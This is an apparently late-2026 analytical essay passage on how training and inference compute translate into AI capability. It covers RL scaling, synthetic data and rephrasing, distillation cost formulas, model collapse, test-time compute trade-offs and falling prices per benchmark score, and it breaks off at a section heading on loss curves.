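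However, RL can in principle create new abilities. Khatri and colleagues describe an earlier study, ProRL, which trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks. The study reported solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities, which suggests that shorter RL runs may have stopped too early to show them. AlphaGo Zero is a clearer case, since it learned Go from random play without any human games. It remains uncertain how often RL creates new abilities in language models at the scale developers now use.

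The ceilings in the Meta study fit a middle position. A larger base model had a much higher ceiling, as expected if pretraining sets the limit. But changing the numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 with the same base model, so a run that levels off may not have exhausted what pretraining provided.

The debate over whether RL creates new abilities has limited relevance to the return on compute, because making an existing ability more reliable also saves compute. A model that finds a proof once in 10,000 attempts is of little use unless someone can easily check all 10,000. If RL raises the success rate to one in two, users get a result that would otherwise have taken thousands of times as much inference compute.

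### Why longer tasks have not slowed progress

Ord's information argument seems to predict trouble as tasks get longer. He cites the writer Steve Newman, who noted that a model practising on month-long projects would get only one bit of feedback a month.

So far, progress on long tasks has sped up. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In Epoch AI's copy of the data, the horizon rises from 91 minutes for o3 in April 2025 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 seven months later. It therefore doubled about every four and a half months, compared with the seven months Ord had cited. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development were still improving rapidly in November 2026.

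One likely reason is that a model need not practise on tasks as long as those it can complete. If it makes a fatal mistake with probability e at each step, it completes n steps half the time when

(1 − e)^n = 0.5, so n ≈ 0.69/e

Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, and a model can learn to make fewer mistakes by training on short tasks, where feedback comes quickly. This formula is too simple because real models can notice mistakes and recover from them, but they can also learn that skill on short tasks.

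Developers can also divide a long project into parts and score each one. A programming task with 50 independent tests can return up to 50 bits of feedback instead of 1. A model working on a computer also gets information from error messages and documents it did not write. Standard RL doesn't train the model to predict this text, but reading it helps the model succeed within the attempt, which gives training more successes to reinforce.

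Better pretraining also helps. In the Meta study, the larger model surpassed the smaller one's results with a sixth of the RL compute. If the lower pretraining losses of 2026 bring a similar benefit, models now learn more from each verdict than they did when Ord made his estimates.

Anthropic's disclosure about training compute suggests that these improvements mattered more than a huge increase in RL. Most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, including RL. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If a tenth of that was RL, which is only a guess, then RL compute grew at most 30-fold for most of the later models. By Ord's exchange rate, a 30-fold increase helps about as much as letting a model think five or six times longer. The models above 10^26 FLOP may have used much more RL, but Anthropic must have improved most of its models without the million-fold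 increase that Ord rightly called unaffordable.

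## Whether synthetic data and distillation change the return on compute

When a model finally solves a hard problem during RL, the developer can save the solution and train other models on it. This is one of several ways to turn compute into training data. Text that a model writes or rewrites is called synthetic data. Like distillation, it can greatly reduce the compute needed to train the next model. But producing the data also takes compute, and the usual training figures leave out most of that compute.

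### Where the new information comes from

Processing data cannot add information about the world that the data did not already contain, a rule known as the data processing inequality. Unchecked text from a model therefore contains no more information about the world than the model's training data did. Synthetic data can still help if something outside the model adds information, or if the new text makes existing information easier to learn.

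| Method | What the developer does | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | has a model rewrite existing documents in other styles or formats | a better arrangement, plus anything the rewriting model already knew |
| Checked problems | has a model write problems and solutions, and keeps the solutions that pass a check | the checker's verdicts |
| Saved RL attempts | keeps the attempts that earned a reward | the verdicts behind the rewards |
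| Distillation | trains a student model on a teacher's text, or on its probabilities for each next token | what the teacher learned from its own training |

A checker's verdict contains little information but can take a lot of compute to obtain. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, identifying the success provides about 10 bits and takes the inference compute of all 1,000 attempts. Any later model can then train on the solution, which is a short text, using little compute. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi K2 models, generates simulated tool-using tasks on a large scale so that it can collect successful attempts and run RL on the tasks.

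A teacher model's probabilities carry more information per token than ordinary text does. After "I really like", a web page contains only the word its author wrote, perhaps "chocolate". The teacher's probabilities also show that "coffee" was nearly as likely and "carburettor" was not, which the student model would otherwise have to learn from many separate sentences.

Synthetic data and distillation are now routine. According to a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, Nvidia used language models to rephrase about 2 trillion tokens of web text, and the Chinese developer Z.ai generated 500 billion tokens of reasoning for its GLM-4.5 models. After pretraining SmolLM3, Hugging Face trained it almost entirely on the outputs of models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.

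### From an encyclopedia article to a trained model

The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes how its developer rephrased factual text for pretraining:

1. Software splits a long article into pieces, of 256 tokens in the report's illustration.
2. A language model rewrites the first piece in a chosen style or from a chosen perspective, with instructions to keep the facts.
3. The model rewrites each later piece with the earlier ones in view, so that the whole stays coherent.
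4. Software joins the pieces into one passage. Working in pieces avoids a common failure, in which a model asked to rewrite a long text shortens it and drops details.
5. A fidelity check compares the meaning of the new passage with that of the original.
6. The passage goes into the pretraining corpus, which has 15.5 trillion tokens in all.

K2's developer tested rephrasing by training an early version of the model on encyclopedia text in three ways and measuring its accuracy on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Accuracy was 23.8% after ten passes over the original text, 27.4% after ten passes over one rephrased version, and 28.9% after one pass over each of ten different rephrasings.

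The model read roughly the same amount of text each time, so training compute hardly differed. Unless the rewriting model added facts, the gain came from how the facts were worded. Repeating a sentence makes a model more likely to memorise its wording, and rewording it ten ways reduces that risk because the versions have little in common except the fact. When the developer applied the method to other large collections, it rephrased each at most twice.

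### What controlled experiments found

Microsoft's Phi models made synthetic pretraining data famous in 2023. They had fewer than 2 billion parameters and learned partly from "textbooks" written by a larger model. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper by the data-curation company DatologyAI, the Phi models outperformed models up to ten times their size with a fraction of the training compute. That fraction does not include the compute used to train the model that wrote the textbooks.

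The textbook method has done less well in controlled tests. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Textbook-style data alone led to notably higher loss than ordinary web text, and rephrased web text alone was no better than the original. But with larger data budgets, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone 5 to 10 times faster.

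That speed-up probably overstates the benefit to a leading developer. The web text in the comparison was unfiltered, so rephrasing also did some of what filtering would have done. The data-scaling comparison kept the model at 1 billion parameters, and extra tokens eventually improve a model of that size very little. A developer with five times the compute would normally train a larger model as well as using more data, and so would need less extra compute to match the mixture. Kang and colleagues also found that larger models tolerated less synthetic text.

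DatologyAI reports similar gains on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture of 40% synthetic and 60% web text. The model needed 23 billion tokens to match the benchmark accuracy of one trained on 180 billion tokens of lightly curated web text, a 7.7-fold speed-up. The speed-up was 2.7-fold over Nvidia's rephrased data mixed with web text in the same proportion. The smaller figure better shows how much the company's method adds to good current practice, though the company sells data curation and has an interest in both results.

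The company also tested whether synthetic textbooks work because they contain a large model's knowledge. It had a model only summarise web pages, and training on the summaries gave results as good as training on Cosmopedia, an open collection of synthetic textbooks, blog posts and stories. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from putting more information into each token, which does not require a knowledgeable teacher model.

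Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, reached a similar conclusion by varying the size of the rewriting model. They asked models to turn web pages into tables, tutorials, lists of questions and answers, or mathematics problems, then mostly trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on half rewritten and half original text. A rewriting model with 1 billion parameters did about as well as one with 27 billion. In Meta's experiments, however, an 8-billion-parameter generator beat one with 3 billion, though increasing the size to 70 billion didn't help further.

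The best version averaged 17.2 across 12 benchmarks, compared with 13.8 for a strong filtered web dataset. The gains were uneven. In one comparison, the table format added almost 19 points on a reading-comprehension test but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, from 9.3 to 7.7. Tables followed by a question and answer look a lot like a reading test, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the test's format.

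This may also explain why the two teams disagree about the best mixture. Kang and colleagues measured loss on varied human writing and found that about 30% rephrased text was best, while Niklaus and colleagues measured benchmark scores and got their best results with 60 to 80%.

### Counting the cost of writing the data

Rewriting means reading one token and writing another, at two operations per parameter each, compared with six for training. If a rephrased passage is about as long as its source and the student trains on it once, then

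(total compute) ÷ (student's training compute) ≈ 1 + f × (4 × N_G)/(6 × N_S)

N_G is the number of parameters in the generator that rewrites the text, N_S is the number in the student, and f is the share of training tokens that are synthetic. Kang and colleagues used a generator with 7 billion parameters. If the student has 1 billion parameters and a third of its training tokens are synthetic, writing the data and training the student together take about 2.6 times the compute of training alone. A 5- to 10-fold speed-up in training then becomes a 2- to 4-fold saving in total compute. For a student with 70 billion parameters, writing the data would add about 2% to the training compute.

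Rewriting looks less favourable when measured in chip time, because models generate text slowly. In the Niklaus and colleagues experiment that used the least GPU time for rewriting, that step took 8 GPU-days. Training the 1.2-billion-parameter student took about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP, or 5 GPU-days on an H100 at 35% utilisation. The experiment that used the most, with a 27-billion-parameter generator and a more elaborate prompt, took over 15 GPU-months of rewriting for a student of the same size.

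Generating synthetic data adds little to the compute needed to train a large model if the developer chooses a small generator. The team later used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to produce FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion synthetic tokens, in about 14,700 GPU-hours. Training on that many tokens at the rate Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B would take about 960,000 GPU-hours, so generating them would add 1.5%. REWIRE, an earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens, took about 352,000 GPU-hours to generate with a 70-billion-parameter model, which would add 45% to the compute for training on its tokens at the same rate.

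None of these totals includes the compute used to train the generator. Omitting it is reasonable for a developer deciding what to do next if someone else has already trained the generator and released its weights, but less so for measuring how much compute a capability requires.

### Spending compute when text is scarce

Synthetic data can also stretch a limited supply of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how much a developer could learn from 200 million tokens if compute were unlimited. Repeating the text or enlarging the model eventually made results worse. Stronger regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small and discourages memorising, prevented this. The team then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling.

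Together, five 1.4-billion-parameter models did as well as the standard method would have done with 3.75 times as much text. The team estimated by extrapolation that this multiple would reach at most 5.17, even with unlimited numbers of models of unlimited size. If each of the five models reads the text 16 times, as the team's rule for ensembles suggests, training takes about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. That is roughly 10,000 times what the Chinchilla ratio would allot to so little text, and nobody would use compute this way if more text were available.

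Distillation reduces the compute needed to use the result. The team had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained one model of that size on a mix of that text and real text. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. A single 300-million-parameter model could also teach a newly initialized model of the same size to outperform it. This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the teacher had not extracted everything the original text contained. One theory is that the student combines what the teacher learned with what it learns for itself, much like an ensemble of two.

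A follow-up study, *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), used rephrasing instead. With the same 200 million tokens and 32 rephrasings of each document, a 300-million-parameter model did as well as it would have with 1.48 times as much real text. Joining all versions of a document into one long "megadoc" raised the factor to 1.64. Splitting the document and inserting a model's explanation of how each part leads to the next raised it to 1.80.

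The rephrasings came from Llama 3.1 8B, which is much more capable than the student, so some of the gain could be distillation. The team argues against this because a student five times as large gained more from the same generator, when a student closer to its teacher might be expected to gain less. They also cite work in which models improved by training on their own rephrasings. But the larger student was still much weaker than the generator, and the team lacked the resources to train a capable generator from the same limited text, which would have been the decisive test.

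Such a small experiment can depend on a large amount of compute spent elsewhere. Writing the 32 rephrasings took about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, more than twice as much as training the student on them. Training Meta's Llama 3 8B, the close predecessor of the model that wrote them, took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times as much as the rephrasing and the student's training combined.

### One teacher and many students

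DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, is the classic example of distillation. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, Google's BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. This apparent 33-fold gain in efficiency leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Including it brings the total to 103% of BERT's compute, for a slightly weaker model. But BERT already existed, so producing DistilBERT required only the additional 3%.

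Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked out at Apple when distillation saves compute overall. With their cost formula slightly simplified,

total FLOP ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the numbers of parameters in the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens each is trained on. The three terms are the compute used to train the student, to run the teacher to produce its predictions, and to train the teacher. Running a teacher three times the size of its student doubles the compute for each token the student learns from, even without counting the teacher's own training.

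Consider a student with 8 billion parameters that would normally need 600 billion tokens. Suppose that a teacher with 24 billion parameters, trained on the same amount of text, lets the student reach the same loss with a quarter of the tokens. (The fourfold saving is invented for the example.) The totals, in units of 10^22 FLOP, are:

| Students | No teacher | New teacher, run again for each student | New teacher, predictions stored and reused | Existing teacher, run again for each student |
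|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 14.4 | 15.8 | 13.0 | 7.2 |
| 6 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 13.7 | 8.6 |
| 20 | 57.6 | 37.4 | 23.8 | 28.8 |

Training a teacher only to distill it into one student takes more than three times as much compute as training the student without distillation. The two methods use the same total compute at six students. If the developer stores the teacher's predictions, distillation uses less in total from five students onwards. If the developer needed the teacher anyway, for instance to sell access to it, distillation halves the compute required, even for a single student.

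Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, on models from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, support this pattern. When they counted the compute used to train the teacher and made only one student from it, ordinary training always gave a better model for the same total compute. When they didn't count the teacher's training, distillation helped at first, but ordinary training caught up once the student had enough tokens or compute. Larger students needed more of both before this happened. A fourfold reduction in compute would therefore not last if the developer kept training the student.

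The team also found that as teachers improved, students stopped benefiting and eventually got worse, because a weak model cannot imitate a much stronger one well. However, some students outperformed their teachers, so the teacher's ability doesn't strictly limit the student's.

### Model collapse

If models learn from models, errors might build up over the generations, with rare subjects disappearing while common ones survive. Suppose one document in a million covers some rare subject, and a model that has learned the right frequencies writes a million new documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them covers the subject. If none does, and the next model trains only on those documents, it can't learn about the subject, and neither can successors trained the same way.

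Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named this decline "model collapse" in 2023 and published their best-known account of it in 2024. In their summary of later work, Kang and colleagues describe two more worrying results by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues. In one, a single round of training on synthetic data raised perplexity significantly. In the other, a 124-million-parameter model trained on simple stories showed the harm when only 1% of its training data was synthetic.

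The main reply is that developers can keep the real data. The rare subject in the example then stays in the training set, though its share may shrink as the developer adds synthetic documents. Kim and colleagues' self-taught model improved only because the researchers mixed real text with the model's own. Niklaus and colleagues also got better results from mixtures than from synthetic text alone with all four of their formats. The difference was large for tutorials (14.3 against 12.3) and tiny for mathematics problems (15.3 against 15.2).

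Kang and colleagues' results fall between the two positions. They saw no sign of collapse with rephrased text, and their fitted curves predicted a lower final loss for mixtures than for web text alone. With textbook-style data, which a model writes from a few keywords instead of a whole document, they saw the kind of damage the collapse papers predict, especially with small amounts of training data. Rephrased text keeps much of the variety of its source document, whereas the variety in textbook-style text comes mostly from the model that wrote it.

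Developers can also filter what models write. Checking answers with a program, or comparing text with its source document, stops some errors from passing to the next model. But filters check correctness more easily than variety. Niklaus and colleagues compared 1,000 mathematics problems from each of two generators. Qwen 3 followed the required format every time, but 115 of its outputs began with the same text. SmolLM2 gave complete solutions only 68% of the time, so a strict filter would have rejected more of its data, even though student models learned more from it.

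Current practice is much closer to the conditions in which collapse does not occur. Developers mix in real text, start from real documents and check many of the outputs. But the experiments by Kang, Niklaus, Kim and their colleagues covered only one round of synthetic data. In practice, each new model may learn from text written by the last one, and the web now contains a great deal of model-written text. The experiments therefore cannot rule out a slow loss of variety over many rounds.

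### Distillation and the speed of catching up

Distillation can make followers look far more efficient than they are. Suppose a leading developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, and six months later a follower uses its outputs to train an equally capable one with 3% of the compute, as DistilBERT nearly did. A trend line through the two models would show the compute requirement falling by a factor of more than 1,000 per year. But a developer without access to a teacher model would still need 10^26 FLOP, because in this example nobody has found a more efficient way to learn from raw data.

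The most discussed case is DeepSeek, which seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months and with less training compute. Nobody has measured how much of such catching up is due to distillation. Lambert and Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain were still debating it in September 2026, in the podcast episode *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* (Lambert, 2026).

Distillation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Including known distilled models did not raise Ho, Denain and colleagues' estimate of progress, and Anson Ho notes that some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found extremely fast progress. Both findings are less certain because developers may not disclose distillation. But mixture-of-experts designs, which DeepSeek uses, save compute in controlled experiments without a teacher model.

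Distillation from other developers' models is a poor explanation for improvement in the best models, because no stronger outside model exists to copy. But a leading developer can distil its own larger models, including unreleased ones. If a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP learned from a teacher trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, counting the compute for both would reduce the apparent efficiency gain by a factor of more than four.

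Rephrased text and checked solutions can improve a frontier model without a stronger teacher. Using a small generator to reorganise web text would save compute if the gains persist in large runs, but the published experiments don't establish that they do. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests, even students with 6.2 billion parameters improved when trained on text from a 1-billion-parameter generator. But each student was trained on only 21 billion tokens, far fewer than the generator, so the generator may well have contained more knowledge than the larger students.

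Training on checked solutions can take a model beyond what its predecessor did reliably. A company might use a great deal of compute to find solutions with one model, train the next model on the correct ones, and then use that model to search for solutions to harder problems. Each new model would learn from a larger stock of solved problems, so it might become more capable even if its own training run stayed the same size. This would look like rising efficiency, but some of the gain would come from the compute used to produce the training data with earlier models.

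## Compute spent when the model answers

A model uses compute after training when it searches for solutions to hard problems or reasons for ten minutes before replying to a user. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, lists the main uses of extra inference compute: generating several answers, deliberating for longer, searching over partial solutions, and checking or reranking the results. An agent, a model that carries out a task on a computer in many steps, can combine all of these for hours.

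### The arithmetic of an answer

Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, the same two that training needs to make a prediction. For a model with N active parameters that generates T tokens,

inference FLOP ≈ 2 × N × T

Training the same model on D tokens took about 6 × N × D, so one answer uses this fraction of the training compute:

(2 × N × T)/(6 × N × D) = T/(3D)

The size of the model cancels out. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, needs 140 billion FLOP for each token it generates:

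| Answer | Tokens | FLOP | Answers that equal the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reply | 500 | 7 × 10^13 | 8.4 billion |
| Long reasoning | 50,000 | 7 × 10^15 | 84 million |

A single long answer takes negligible compute compared with training. But if ten million users each asked for one a day, in just over eight days the answers would take as much compute as the training run.

Reading a token takes about as many operations as writing one, which matters for agents. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens to its context. If the model reprocessed its whole context at every step, it would read about 10 million tokens. Servers avoid this by storing intermediate results, so the model processes each of the 200,000 tokens only once, a 50-fold reduction. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long agent tasks now dominate the traffic on production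 systems. In its benchmark of such tasks, stored results cover more than 95% of what the model has to read. Even with stored results, the model still compares each new token with all the earlier ones, and the rule of two operations per parameter doesn't count that work.

### Extra attempts need a way to choose

The chance that at least one attempt succeeds rises quickly with the number of attempts, but somebody still has to pick out the right one. This is easy when a program can check a proof or run tests on a piece of code. It is harder when the checker makes mistakes. Take a checker that accepts every right answer and also 1% of the wrong ones:

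| Share of attempts that are right | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 10% | 92% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

Generating more attempts does not change these proportions. On the hardest problems, most of the answers the checker accepts are wrong, and only a better checker or a better model will help. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) similarly finds, in a simplified mathematical model, that extra samples beat extra training when answers are scored well and the task is easy enough, and that this advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

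Without a checker, a developer can take the most common answer from many attempts. This works if the model's mistakes are scattered across different answers. If the model gives the right answer in 30% of attempts and one particular wrong answer in 40%, voting over many attempts will almost certainly select the wrong one.

Longer reasoning also stops helping at some point. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that very long chains of reasoning can lower accuracy because errors accumulate. If a model never learned the date of an obscure battle, more reasoning won't help unless it can look the date up.

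### How much training an answer can replace

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) describe in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* how researchers worked out the basic trade-off between training and inference. In 2023, Nikhil Sardana and colleagues added the compute for serving users to the Chinchilla formula, and the revised formula favours smaller models trained for longer. In 2024, teams led by Charlie Snell and Bradley Brown found that a small model given many attempts could match or beat a larger one. Both teams used existing models, whereas Roberts and colleagues asked how developers should train a model if they know in advance how many attempts it will get.

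They added a third penalty to the formula, for having only k attempts:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

L now measures how often all k attempts fail. The developer has a fixed training budget, 6ND, and a fixed inference budget, 2Nk, so with a smaller model it can afford more attempts as well as more training tokens. The rule for the best size therefore gains a term:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β + γ × G/k^γ

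The new term pushes the best size down, so the developer should train a smaller model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

The team tested this on 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, they compared models with equal training compute and equal inference compute. A 37-million-parameter model could make 27 attempts and succeeded on 49.9% of the passages, while the best model from the usual Chinchilla range, with 455 million parameters, could make two attempts and succeeded on 27.3%. Small models with many attempts also did better on the other seven tasks, and the advantage remained after fine-tuning on the three tasks where the team tried it.

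These results support the direction of the trade more than its size, because every model was tiny and every task simple. The score also counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, which overstates the performance of the model with 27 attempts when nobody can identify the correct attempt.

For large models, the exchange rate is very uncertain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* gives a common approximation, in which accuracy depends on a weighted sum of two logarithms:

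accuracy ≈ f(a × log C_train + b × log C_inference)

To keep accuracy the same while cutting training compute, a developer needs

training factor saved = (inference factor added)^(b/a)

The two earlier estimates that Ord used, 1,000 times the inference compute in place of 100 times the training compute, imply that b/a is about two thirds. The guide states that a model with 7 billion parameters can match one with 70 billion on reasoning tasks by generating 64 times as many tokens. Each token takes a tenth of the FLOP, so the smaller model uses only 6.4 times the inference compute. If both models were compute-optimal, the larger one took about 100 times the training compute, and b/a would be 2.5. The guide makes this claim in a short question-and-answer passage, so it deserves little weight. The two rates also concern different tasks, and there is probably no single rate for all tasks.

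Even at a known exchange rate, the better choice depends on how many answers people want. Take Ord's rate and two ways to reach the same quality:

| | Smaller model, long answers | Larger model, short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Each answer | 10^17 FLOP | 10^15 FLOP |

A short answer takes 10^14 FLOP from the smaller model and 10^15 FLOP from the larger one, which has ten times the parameters. Training the larger model and using its short answers takes the same total compute as letting the smaller model reason once there are 10 billion answers. A laboratory that wants only a few thousand proofs should therefore use the smaller model and let it reason. A company whose billion users each want a hundred answers of that quality needs 100 billion answers, so it should train the larger model.

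### The falling price of a fixed score

Few companies disclose the inference compute behind an answer, but they do publish prices. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, first released in November 2025, combined historical prices with the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They then fitted

log(price of running the benchmark) = constant + c₁ × (score, in log-odds) + c₂ × t

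If c₂ is negative, the price of a given score falls by a factor of e^(−c₂) a year. The estimates include only models that beat all earlier ones on score, price or both. The price fell 5.3-fold a year on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold on contest mathematics and 4.7-fold on software engineering. The software engineering estimate comes from 13 data points, and its 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32.

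The team then tried to separate the effect of better algorithms from the effects of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to cost. The team therefore treated the price trend for open models as technical progress and divided it by the improvement in hardware, which they estimated as a 30% fall in the price of a FLOP each year.

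| Fall in price per year | GPQA Diamond | Contest mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6 times | 4.7 times |
| Open-weight models, after removing cheaper hardware | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |
| All models ÷ open-weight models | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |

The third row is their estimate of algorithmic progress, about 3-fold a year, and the fourth is a rough measure of competition. In the third row, the two benchmarks give similar estimates, which is encouraging, but each has a 90% interval from about 1.5 to 7 or 8. The result also depends on which models are included. With every open-weight model included, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper hardware alone should have lowered it. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of the added models had different goals, such as speed.

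"Algorithmic" here includes better data, distillation, mixture-of-experts designs and a shift of compute from inference to training, as in Llama 3 8B. The 3-fold figure is close to some estimates of training efficiency, but the two measure different savings, and a developer can increase one by reducing the other.

Epoch AI finds a faster fall in cost. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen 13-fold each year. The cost fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. In the paper's main example, a model from OpenAI's o3 series scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 at about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold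 drop. This drop is far larger than is typical, since at 13-fold a year the cost would have fallen less than 50-fold over the same period.

The price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for something new, until competitors catch up. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern, with prices falling 31-fold a year for the highest GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Any average rate therefore depends on how many of its score levels are recent.

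A more conventional price index gives a much lower rate. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used 21,024 posted prices and a capability scale built from 64 benchmarks. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at a given capability fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The prices of individual models fell only 7% a year. The decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices, and half of it occurred in February and September 2025.

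Zhu's result is compatible with Epoch AI's because Zhu measures the price per token and Epoch AI measures the price per answer. If a new model has the same price per token but needs a tenth of the tokens to reach the same score, only Epoch AI's measure falls, by a factor of ten. Zhu also averages over all the models on sale. When Zhu follows only the cheapest model above a fairly high level of capability, the price per token falls 2.3-fold a year. Fewer tokens per answer and rapid price falls at newly reached capability levels probably explain much of the remaining gap. Zhu tried to settle this by pricing completed tasks, but had only one set of token counts, from the summer of 2026, and could not establish whether the price per task had risen or fallen. The data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so they cannot test the 13-fold figure.

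### Why price, FLOP and energy fall at different rates

The different measures share some factors and not others:

FLOP per answer = tokens × FLOP per token

energy per answer = tokens × FLOP per token × energy per FLOP

price per answer = tokens × FLOP per token × cost per FLOP × mark-up

A model with a third as many active parameters lowers all three by the same factor. A price war, or a cheaper chip that uses just as much electricity, lowers only the price. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that AI companies run at a loss, so investor subsidies may explain part of the fall in price. A constant subsidy lowers the price only once, so it can't explain a steady decline, but a growing one would make technical progress look faster than it was.

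Few studies measure energy use directly. Gundlach and colleagues compare their 3-fold annual rate with an experiment by Jon Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who found that energy efficiency rose 3.1-fold from 2023 to 2025 with hardware held constant. That is about 1.8-fold a year, well below the 3-fold rate.

Cost per FLOP is a poor guide to the cost of inference, because chips often wait for data from memory. To generate one token for one user, a chip has to read all of the model's weights. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so a model with 70 gigabytes of weights takes at least 21 milliseconds per token. At that rate, the long answer in the first table would take 17 minutes, although the chip could do the arithmetic in about 7 seconds. Companies close most of this gap by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the weights produces a token for each of them.

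Li (2026) built an index for Epoch AI that includes memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP (*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while its computing power in FLOP grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could thus do about 1.8 times as much agent work as the year before, even if the models had not changed.

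### Cheaper answers and bigger bills

The cost of running the best models rose while the price of a fixed score was falling. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

The two trends are compatible because one is in the price of a fixed level of quality and the other is in the price of the best quality available. Suppose the best answer to a question costs $1 this year. Next year, an equally good answer costs 10 cents, and a better one, from a larger model that reasons for longer, costs $5. Users who always want the best answer will spend more every year, however fast older capabilities get cheaper.

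Some of the progress on benchmarks therefore comes from higher spending on each answer. Gundlach and colleagues found that, among the models on their price frontier, GPQA Diamond scores improved about half as fast when they held the cost of running the benchmark fixed. On contest mathematics, holding cost fixed slowed progress by only about 15%. They suggest this is because reinforcement learning, which can raise scores without making each answer more expensive, contributed more there. The GPQA Diamond estimate is fragile, because controlling for cost made no difference among the seven models that set new records on that benchmark.

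### No single capability per unit of compute

A model's score is a curve, not a number, because more inference compute can raise it, as it did for o1. That complicates the compute efficiency gain, which requires two models to be equally capable. Take two invented models with the same training compute:

| Tokens per question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 55% | 60% |
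| 100,000 | 58% | 75% |

Model A used its training compute better if users want quick replies, and model B did if they can wait. Neither is more capable overall. Changing the units of capability cannot settle which is better, because the models' ranking depends on how much compute they can use to answer.

An efficiency gain is therefore meaningful only at a stated inference budget. Without one, evaluators can mistake gains from heavier use of inference for gains from better training. For example, the long-reasoning Qwen3-30B-A3B would have had a smaller advantage over Alibaba's older model if tokens had been capped. For this reason, Gundlach and colleagues ask evaluators to publish the cost of each run alongside the score.

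The same ambiguity applies to the world's stock of chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports Epoch AI's estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once on frontier models, or almost 2 billion on cheaper ones. Which group amounts to more intelligence depends on the work. A billion weak agents could answer routine letters but might never find a proof that one strong agent finds in an afternoon.

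## How the intelligence gained is measured

The size of a compute efficiency gain depends on what counts as capability. Researchers mostly measure capability by pretraining loss, indices that combine many benchmarks, or the length of the tasks a model can complete. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published enough data to compare these measures. The measures give different rates of improvement, and sometimes differ on which of two models is better.

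### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

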